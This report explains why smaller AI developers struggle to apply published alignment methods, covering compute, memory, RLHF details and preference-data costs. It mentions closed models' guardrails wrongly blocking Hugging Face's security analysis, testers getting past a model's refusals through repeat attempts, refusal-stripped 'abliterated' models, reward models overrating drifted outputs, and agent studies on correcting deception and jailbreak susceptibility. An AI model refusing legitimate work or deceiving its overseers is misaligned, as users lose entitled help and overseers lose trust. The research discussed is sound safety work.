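# Why smaller AI developers struggle to use published alignment methods

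## Who smaller developers are and what the published methods require

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI model act as its developers and users intend, and for keeping it from helping with serious harm. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models that are among the most capable of their time, and they have published many of their methods. Anyone can read how to train a language model on human judgements of its answers, how to have a model criticise answers against written principles, or how to look inside a model for hidden aims.

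Some models still lack good safeguards even though methods for building them are published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two strong Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro refused some cyberattack tasks, but the testers got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts.

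A paper explains the idea behind a method, but using the method also takes computing power, data, staff and a good deal of unwritten know-how. Developers differ enormously in how much of these they have, which is a large part of why some don't use public methods, or don't use them well.

### Four groups of smaller developers

A smaller developer is any organisation that trains or substantially retrains models with fewer resources than frontier developers have. The term covers four groups with little in common.

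The richest smaller developers, such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, train their own models from scratch and often release the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that weights are the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent a model's knowledge. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model.

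Smaller developers can still be large companies. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for a model released in July 2026. K3 ranked third on the tests of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a download of about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised Nvidia graphics cards, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Mistral raised $3.3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $24 billion. Even so, computing capacity can run short at companies of this size. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing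 the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Safety experiments at such a company compete with paying customers for the same chips.

Non-profit and public laboratories mostly work with less. The best-known non-profit among them is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which makes the Tülu models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. South Korea's government backs A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan for initial training based on 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days, which comes to about 860,000 chip-hours. 褚 (2026) reports in *海外开源模型重新提速* that the American start-up Reflection, a well-funded follower, ran 10,500 Nvidia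 GB300 chips for four weeks on a single later stage of training for its first model, Beam. That stage took about seven million chip-hours.

Start-ups that retrain other firms' models skip the most expensive step. Cursor, which sells a code editor, made its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said publicly that about a quarter of the total computing power went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to VentureBeat. For the next version, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes further training on a large body of code, followed by reinforcement learning in a simulated working environment. Cognition, another coding company, disclosed only that its SWE-1.5 model used "a strong open-source model as the base", according to Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*. Such a firm inherits whatever safety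 training the base model had and then trains over it, and its customers may not know whose safety training that was.

The last group is individuals who fine-tune existing models, which means giving them a short extra round of training. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts a very large number of these fine-tuned models. Xinhua, citing Hugging Face data, reports that Alibaba's models had more user-made variants in March 2026 than Google's and Meta's combined. Some of this work undermines safety. CBS News found that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests, returns more than 8,000 models.

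A method that costs $1 million would take 0.03% of the money Mistral raised in September. No hobbyist could pay for it.

### How far behind they are

The gap in resources matters more because the models are strong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the strongest open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag is the average time between the two dates. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

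The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI gives two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and the leading laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. AISI put the lag in cyberattack skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

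Even with a lag of eight months, a dangerous capability that appears in a frontier model in spring can appear by winter in a model that anyone can download, from a developer with a fraction of the safety staff. In a late October case on the same Epoch AI list, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

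### From base model to release

Each safety method applies at a particular stage of building a model. The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. Developers address safety at this stage mainly by choosing which text to include. Tencent, for example, says it removed material that teaches cyberattacks from its Hy4 model's training data, CafeF reports.

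Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and plant breeders' rights. Ai2's Tülu 3 405B gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Some companies release the base model by itself, as Baidu did with ERNIE 5.5 Flash in November 2026. Developers who build on that version have to do all the later training themselves, including safety training.

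Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, and Lambert divides it into three kinds of optimisation. The first is instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. At this stage the developer adds a safety data mix, a set of examples meant to teach the model when to refuse and when to help.

The next stage is preference tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the best one, producing preference data. The developer uses these data to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Preference data are on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Two variants reduce the human work. With AI feedback, a judge model makes the comparisons. In constitution-based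 training, a model criticises, revises and compares answers using a written set of principles.

The remaining kind of optimisation is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model practises on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics or code. It mainly raises capability, so a developer's earlier test results may no longer hold. Reflection spent four weeks running reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, and Beam was still in final red-teaming in early October 2026, before the planned release of its weights.

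Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its failures. An interpretability audit searches the model's internal computation for hidden aims or unsafe behaviour. Auditors often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the internal activity into features a person can try to name. A dangerous-capability test measures whether the model can help with severe harm, such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The most laborious of these tests is the uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not.

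At release, the developer either keeps the model on its own servers or gives away the weights, and this choice determines which safeguards still work. AISI points out that monitoring, filtering requests and answers, and banning abusive users all require control over access, so nobody can enforce them on every copy of an open-weight model. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily. Mistral warned users of Large 4 that the protections on its own servers do not carry over automatically, and that teams who host the model themselves must build their own.

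### What a developer can publish

"Published" can mean five different things, and they leave very different amounts of work to the reader.

A paper describes a method and its results but seldom gives every choice that made the method work. Proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that many RLHF systems use, dates from 2017. Five years later, Huang and colleagues published an article called "The 37 implementation details of proximal policy optimization". *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), which covers how published methods enter seven open-source training frameworks, cites that article. Lambert thinks no book could give an exact RLHF recipe for a specific need, and he sees this as the reason a large industry sells such training as a service.

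Code settles many of those details, but running it requires data and chips. Developers release data less often than code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The Swiss consortium did release its data, along with its weights and training code. Cursor has described how it trained Composer but has not released the additional training data.

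Smaller developers save the most work when they can download a component that is already trained. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a safety classifier, a model that only judges content. The user writes a policy as a yes-or-no question ("Does this content promote physical violence?") and attaches a text or an image. The classifier compares its probabilities for "yes" and "no" and returns a score. A company that downloads it doesn't have to repeat Mistral's work of reconciling public datasets with conflicting labels, generating pairs of texts that break one rule while respecting a very similar one, and merging several trained versions. The licence is permissive, and the classifier runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral itself reports that the classifier matches rivals up to seven times its size.

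A hosted service requires even less of the user, who sends text and gets a classification back. Mistral lists its hosted moderation classifier as free. But the user depends on the service's owner, who can change the price or the model, or close the service.

### Fixed costs, per-unit costs and the alignment tax

The cost of any of these methods has two parts:

total = F + v × n

F is the fixed cost, which a developer pays once regardless of scale. It covers engineers to build the system, trial runs, and test environments. The per-unit cost v is the price of one more item, such as a preference label or a test run, and n is the number of items.

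AISI's cyber tests are a good example of the difference. One test takes place on a simulated corporate network of about 20 hosts, where a complete 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But specialists had to design and build the network before anyone could run the test, and a developer without such specialists can't get a test like this for the price of a run.

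Part of this spending is an alignment tax, meaning the money, time or capability a developer gives up to make a model safer. The loss of capability can be easy to see. Moonshot AI counted 13 of 80 tasks on which Claude Fable 5 went to a fallback, and one that it refused, on an in-house coding benchmark that includes cybersecurity tasks. That count comes from a competitor, but Hugging Face met the same problem during a real security incident. CBS News reports that when the company investigated a break-in to its servers in 2026, the guardrails of advanced closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, and the company turned to open-weight models.

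Some safety spending also improves the product. Lambert says preference tuning improves the style of answers and brings a small gain in capability, so a developer would pay for much of it even if it ignored safety. Dangerous-capability tests do little for ordinary customers, which makes them easy to cut. Outside groups that grade companies on safety may find it hard to tell a developer that could not afford the tests from one that chose not to run them.

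To keep calculations comparable across methods, this report uses a hypothetical company of 30 people. It post-trains an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters and has $2 million a year for post-training and testing together. Lambert writes that training language models often involves technical teams of tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computing, so the company is at the bottom of that range. Even at 28 cents per chip-hour, far below what such chips rent for, Reflection's four weeks of reinforcement learning would use up the company's whole annual budget.

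Suppose a method has a fixed cost of $500,000 and a per-unit cost of $5 (both numbers are invented). The example company needs 20,000 items and pays $600,000, which is 30% of its budget and $30 per item. A frontier developer that needs a million items pays $5.5 million, or $5.50 per item. Halving the per-unit cost would save the frontier developer 45% of its bill and the example company about 8%. The example company would benefit more if somebody else paid the fixed cost and gave away the result, as Mistral did with its classifier.

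## Computing power and expertise for preference training

OpenAI published the main steps of RLHF before the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. To use it, a developer needs enough chips to hold several copies of a model at once, and people who can tell whether the training is working.

### The three steps of RLHF

The first step is instruction tuning on example answers written by people. OpenAI did this in 2020 to teach models to summarise Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt that project from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), using 116,722 posts with human-written summaries for this step.

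The second step trains the reward model on preference data. The developer copies the model from the first step, gives the copy a new output layer that produces a single score, and trains it to predict which of two answers people chose. The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking competitors from the results of one-on-one contests. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer y_c to the rejected answer y_r is

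P = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the developer minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 88%. With that lead, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if they chose the other, and training changes the scores much more in the second case.

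In the third step the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a restraint, the model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

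Here π is the model in training, π_SFT is a frozen copy of the model from the first step, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much their probabilities differ. The developer chooses β. Huang and colleagues set it at 0.05, so a divergence of 20 lowers the reward by one point.

The classic algorithm for this step, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much each update can change the model. It uses another network, the value model, to predict the final reward from each point in an unfinished answer. PPO compares these predictions with the actual reward to help estimate how much each token contributed.

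Lambert explains why developers use RLHF instead of just collecting more examples for a model to imitate. Imitation pushes a model towards particular next tokens, while RLHF judges whole answers and also shows the model which answers to avoid. Lambert says the effects of RLHF carry over to new subjects far better, but that it costs far more than instruction tuning.

### Memory for 32 billion parameters

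Much of the extra cost comes from having to hold several models in memory at once. A frozen parameter takes two bytes, while one being trained takes about 16: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which training should move it) and twelve for the optimiser, which stores a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages.

The language model that the example company is training, usually called the policy, has 32 billion parameters and needs 512 GB of memory. A value model of the same size needs another 512 GB, and the frozen reference and reward models need 64 GB each. An Nvidia H100, the chip used in most published cost figures, has 80 GB.

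| Method | Models in memory | Total | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value, reference, reward | 1,152 GB | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning without a value model | Policy, reference, reward | 640 GB | 8, with nothing to spare |
| Direct preference optimisation | Policy, reference | 576 GB | 8 |
| Direct preference optimisation with low-rank adapters | Frozen model, small trained adapters | About 69 GB | 1 |

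These totals leave out the memory needed for writing answers and for activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while it processes text. Real projects therefore need a good deal more. By the same arithmetic, PPO on Huang and colleagues' largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, takes about 250 GB. They had machines with eight H100s, or 640 GB, and still moved the reference and reward models to ordinary computer memory, partly because their software split the optimiser's data among the chips but kept a full copy of the policy's weights on each.

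Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the writing of new answers. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with a quantity computed from the two language models:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_c|x) / π_SFT(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_SFT(y_r|x)])

An answer scores well if the model being trained gives it a higher probability than the starting model did. Training directly widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, using a procedure much like ordinary supervised training.

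DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no feedback on mistakes the model begins to make during training. Its implicit scores may also be less accurate than a reward model's. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on the same pairs in the same order, using four random seeds at each of three model sizes. DPO predicted people's choices less accurately at every size. They suspect DPO's task is harder because it must change the probabilities of many tokens, while a reward model can adjust one output layer.

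Developers can save 512 GB of memory by using a reinforcement learning method that doesn't need a value model. Group relative policy optimisation, the best-known method of this kind, has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Generating the extra answers takes more computing time. The method also gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalises a good paragraph in a bad answer along with the rest.

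Low-rank adapters save the most memory. The developer freezes the model and trains small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. If the adapters amount to 1% of the model's parameters, they take about 5 GB on top of the frozen model's 64 GB. DPO then doesn't need a separate reference model, because switching the adapters off restores the starting model. However, adapters limit how much training can change the model. They are often enough for a narrow change in behaviour, but may fall short when a developer wants to rework a model across many subjects.

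Using a smaller reward model would be a poor way to save memory. The frozen reward model accounts for only 64 of PPO's 1,152 GB. Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' choices with those of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that served as an outside judge. The reward model with 6.9 billion parameters agreed with GPT-3.5 77% of the time, while the one-billion-parameter version agreed only about 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choices.

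### What a run costs

Renting chips has become more expensive for small developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) prices Ai2's work on the models at $2 per H100-hour. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), citing the data firm Silicon Data, puts the rental rate at just under $2 in January 2026 and close to $3 by August. Providers' list prices are higher. On 10 October, IntuitionLabs found prices of $3.99 at Lambda and Runpod and $6.88 for on-demand use at Amazon's cloud service. The cloud company Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. For the example company, $4 is a fair working figure.

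Olmo 3 is a useful case because its largest model also has 32 billion parameters and Ettinger and colleagues report in unusual detail how long it took to develop. The Olmo 3 Think version took about 56 days from the start of pretraining to final evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. That would cost $2.75 million at their rate of $2 per GPU-hour, or $5.5 million at $4. Post-training took about nine of those days. Renting the entire cluster for nine days at $4 per GPU-hour would cost $885,000, or 44% of the example company's annual budget.

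The individual stages differ a great deal in cost:

- For supervised training, the team tried four learning rates (the size of each training step) in parallel, on 256 chips each for 36 hours. That is 36,864 chip-hours, or $147,000 at $4. Evaluation and merging took another 12 hours or so.
- For preference tuning the team used DPO, with 64 chips per job and about 18 hours for a full set of learning rates. One job that ran for all 18 hours would use 1,152 chip-hours and cost $4,600. The stage still stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable.
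- The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and technical problems wasted at least one of them. The team later continued its best run for 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Those three weeks alone come to 112,896 chip-hours, or $452,000.

Preference tuning, the part most closely tied to RLHF, was the cheap part. The example company could run 20 DPO jobs of that size in a year for $92,000, less than 5% of its budget. It could also use 16 chips instead of 64 and finish each job in roughly three days.

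Full PPO costs more but is still affordable. Two servers with eight H100s each would hold the four models but leave only 128 GB of memory for everything else. If the company rents four servers for five days instead, each attempt costs $15,400. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning cost much more, partly because it trained the model to write long chains of reasoning, which take far more computing than short chat answers.

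These sums apply only if the company can find chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for rental capacity in spring 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* shows late October rates well above their January level for every Nvidia model it covers. The company must also already know what to run. Ettinger and colleagues' 56 days exclude the research behind the recipe, which the team developed on models of seven billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. Even then, the team had to repeat each stage with different settings because, it explains, theory gives little guidance on which settings will suit a given base model.

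### Details missing from the papers

Huang and colleagues took on the Reddit project because other teams had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF results. They chose summaries because they are short and easy to judge, which makes each experiment quick. They listed 25 details, many of which a reader of only the original paper would have missed.

A language model ends an answer by writing an invisible marker. Texts in a training batch must have equal length, so the software fills the short ones with padding, often using the end marker as a shortcut. Because training ignores padding, it also ignores the real end markers. The model therefore never learns to write one, and it often carries on after its answer should have finished. Nothing crashes, so the developer may mistake the rambling for a weakness of the model.

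Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also causes problems. With dropout on, the same answer gets different probabilities each time the network processes it. The penalty for drift and PPO's limits on the size of each update both compare such probabilities, so they become unreliable. Huang and colleagues switch dropout off.

The reward model's score is valid only at the end marker, because training doesn't adjust the scores at other positions, which are nearly always negative. An unfinished summary therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the language model to finish within the length limit.

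OpenAI's code clarified some details that its paper did not. Huang and colleagues noticed a small error in the paper's formula for the reward layer's starting weights only because the code had a square root that the paper lacked. They still had to guess at other details. OpenAI had trained on a million episodes with fewer than 117,000 posts, so they made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused the posts.

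The reproduction worked. GPT-3.5 preferred the best large model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two runs with the smallest model failed. They drifted about 50 and 85 units from the starting model, which at β = 0.05 meant penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points. The reward model overrated their summaries by more than the penalty, so their total reward was higher than that of the successful runs. An engineer who watched only the reward would therefore have kept the worst models, whose summaries GPT-3.5 preferred to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

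Open-source libraries now handle many of these details. TRL, from Hugging Face, has ready-made programs for supervised training, reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimisation, and it works with low-rank adapters. OpenRLHF is built for larger jobs and spreads the policy, value, reference and reward models over many chips, using software designed for speed to generate answers. A small team that starts from either library doesn't have to discover the dropout problem for itself.

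A team using the libraries still has to choose β and judge whether a rising reward means better answers. Lambert writes that good practice for reward models is not firmly established and depends on the application. Huang, Noukhovitch and Lambert all worked on Olmo 3, and that team still had to search for its settings by trial and error. A start-up with one engineer who has read the papers will need more trials and take longer to recognise the failed ones.

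### Automated researchers

AI agents may be able to supply some of the missing expertise. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an open-source agent that fine-tunes models to correct safety failures with little human work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed in August with a larger experiment, in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

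For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results. They could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code to enforce this.

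Each method's score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five tests, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

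Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people worked on. The comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%, but the people's figure is an average over six proposals. The agents' method did only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

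Price may be the more relevant comparison for a small developer. An agent cost about $4 an hour in Claude fees, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. At that rate, a specialist working 2,000 hours a year costs $300,000, as much as 65 of the DPO jobs above. Five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, and five H200s for the same period add about $1,300 at Nebius's October rate of $5.40 an hour each. Correcting one failure in a small model would therefore cost around $2,300, plus scoring and monitoring. Anthropic has released the software for anyone to use.

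Chen and colleagues also tried a model of the example company's size, GLM-4-32B, and had the agents work on ten failures at once. Twelve agents with eight H100s each ran for seven days. At $4 per chip-hour and $4 per agent-hour, the run would cost about $73,000, excluding scoring, or under 4% of the company's budget. The agents reached nearly 80% of their final score on the first day, so the company could stop then and spend about $10,000.

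The improvement was modest, though. An automated audit rated the model's worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer, and the average fell from 6.20 to 4.92. The agents found methods that scored more than twice as well, but the experiment's rules excluded them because they made the model refuse harmless requests. Of 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much.

The agents used technical judgement in choosing a training method. In a side experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited them to plain supervised training on any data except the forbidden sources, and the agents closed 4.5% of the gap. They closed 18.7% when they could also add a KL term that tied the model to a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restrictions on method. These were single runs on one small model, but they suggest that a firm that knows only the simplest kind of fine-tuning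 can't make up for it with more examples.

However, the agents depend on good tests, which someone has to choose. A team of agents working against a single test for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Chen and colleagues checked every test by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 answers for each.

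The checks for lost capability were also too small to catch some declines. All ten winning methods made models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They still passed because a check with 200 prompts could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Halving that threshold would take about 800 prompts for every version the agents submit. A company whose customers rely on exact formatting would want to pay for the larger check, but its engineers would first have to notice that the smaller one was missing these declines.

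Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work can look convincing while containing systematic mistakes, leaving people wrongly confident. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using fixed tests to determine what works. An earlier version of their study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*; the later title drops "Reliably" and restricts the claim to well-characterised failures.

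Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A start-up that corrects deception in its model and then trains the model for weeks to write code might have to pay for the agents again.

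## The price of human preference data

A preference-tuning job with DPO would cost the example company about $4,600 in chip rental. The human judgements used in training could cost a hundred times as much. A firm with $2 million a year therefore has to decide how much of this data to buy, if any, and what to use instead.

### Prices and volumes

Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that one item of human preference data costs $1 to $10, sometimes more, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 50,000 human comparisons would cost the example company $50,000 to $500,000, or 2.5% to 25% of its yearly budget.

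Two early projects suggest how much data a developer might want. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked several answers to each prompt, so the number of comparisons was larger. A year later, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. At Lambert's prices, these would cost $1.4 million to $14 million. Even the lower figure is 70% of the example company's budget.

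The price range is wide partly because some comparisons take far more work than others. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of human comparisons that Nvidia commissioned and released. For an average item, a labeller reads the conversation so far and two answers, which together run to about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. The labeller then writes a justification of 10 to 50 words and may search the internet to check facts.

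If all this takes ten minutes, a generalist on $30 an hour earns $5 per judgement and a specialist on $90 an hour earns $15 (both wages are invented). Wang and colleagues had at least three people judge every item, so one finished item would cost at least $15 with generalists or $45 with specialists, in wages alone. At $45 each, 50,000 items would cost $2.25 million, more than the example company's whole budget.

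### Buying from a vendor

Developers often buy comparisons through data vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the labellers. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes the buying process, in which a newcomer's first difficulty is getting a vendor's attention. Vendors can organise only so many qualified people at once, so they favour customers with large budgets, influential names or the prospect of much bigger orders later. A little-known 30-person company may wait a long time.

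Buyers also have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. If a company's model isn't ready in time, the company may be unable to postpone the work because the vendor has already assigned its workforce.

Vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from openly releasing the data they bought, sometimes in the fine print. This matters most to non-profits such as Ai2, which publish their training data as a matter of policy and would have to negotiate to remove the clause. Lambert also reports that vendors repeatedly delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. A vendor has less to lose when a small customer makes that threat.

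The buyer and vendor next agree on instructions for the labellers, and mistakes in these are expensive. Wang and colleagues asked their code labellers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the resulting 8,857 code comparisons picked the better program 65.5% of the time on one benchmark, while a model trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons did so 68.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark rewards only correct code, while their labellers also rewarded readable code. The labels may suit a company that wants readable code, but a company that wanted only correct code would have paid for labels that didn't measure it well.

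Deliveries then arrive weekly. Lambert's example of a smaller contract is worth about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration. The buyer inspects the labels, and the two sides narrow down what they want. Buyers can expect to throw away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

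Discarded data raises the real price. If p is the price per item and d is the share that the buyer discards, each usable item costs

p / (1 − d)

so an item priced at $5 costs $7.14 if the buyer discards 30%.

A team without a working training pipeline can waste money on preference data. A team buying this data has to train on each batch within days, test the result and tell the vendor what to change. It also needs to keep a recent version of its model running to supply the answers that people compare. If the first batches don't improve the model, a team without a working pipeline can't tell whether the labels, the instructions or its own training code are at fault. Meanwhile, the deliveries continue, and the team pays for judgements on answers from a model it doesn't trust. By the time it has fixed its code, the data may be out of date.

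Lambert thinks it likely that even experienced developers have spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model, and he calls this a cost of doing business. One failed $500,000 contract would use up a quarter of the example company's budget for the year.

### What public datasets can replace

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Contract terms are one reason. He also says frontier laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which gives them little reason to share it.

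The largest recent public collections are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 items: 18,638 on general subjects, 4,918 on science and mathematics, 8,857 on code in 14 programming languages, and 8,063 in 13 natural languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI managed most of them, and another vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual part. At Lambert's prices, a collection of this size would cost about $40,000 to $400,000, and possibly more given how many people judged each item. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use the data commercially if they credit the source.

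Wang and colleagues published the collection method in detail. Three to five people independently rated each pair of answers on a six-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", with no option for a tie. If anyone marked both answers as invalid, the team dropped the item. Otherwise it kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the item if even those were more than two points apart. Labellers needed a relevant degree for the science part and experience as software engineers for the code part.

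However, the answers in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, including versions of Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and several Mistral models. The example company is training a different model, which makes different mistakes. Comparisons between two Gemma answers can't show how people would react to a bad habit that only the company's model has. Lambert therefore considers on-policy data, which uses answers from the model being trained, particularly important for RLHF.

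The study he cites for this tests a related but narrower point. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train an early eight-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Tülu 3 separately with each of 17 reward models. They first scored the reward models on their own benchmark, then scored the trained language models on nine standard tests. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on those tests.

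| Starting point of the reward model | Source of its training prompts | Reward model's benchmark score | Language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Same as in PPO, in some cases with others added | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Different from PPO | 66 to 67 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Same as in PPO, in some cases with others added | 69 to 73 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but produced the smallest gains. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are built on the same base model, so sharing a base model wasn't enough to ensure larger gains. A company that downloads the top reward model from a public ranking could therefore get almost no improvement from it.

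Malik and colleagues varied the reward model's starting point and its training prompts. They didn't compare newly bought human judgements of Tülu's answers with older judgements of other models' answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the example company would gain from buying its own data. They advise copying the recipe behind a good reward model and training a new one from one's own model, which is cheap if the data are free. At $4 per chip-hour, their eight-billion-parameter reward model took 64 chip-hours (about $260) for each pass through the data, and their 70-billion-parameter one took 1,280 chip-hours (about $5,100) in total.

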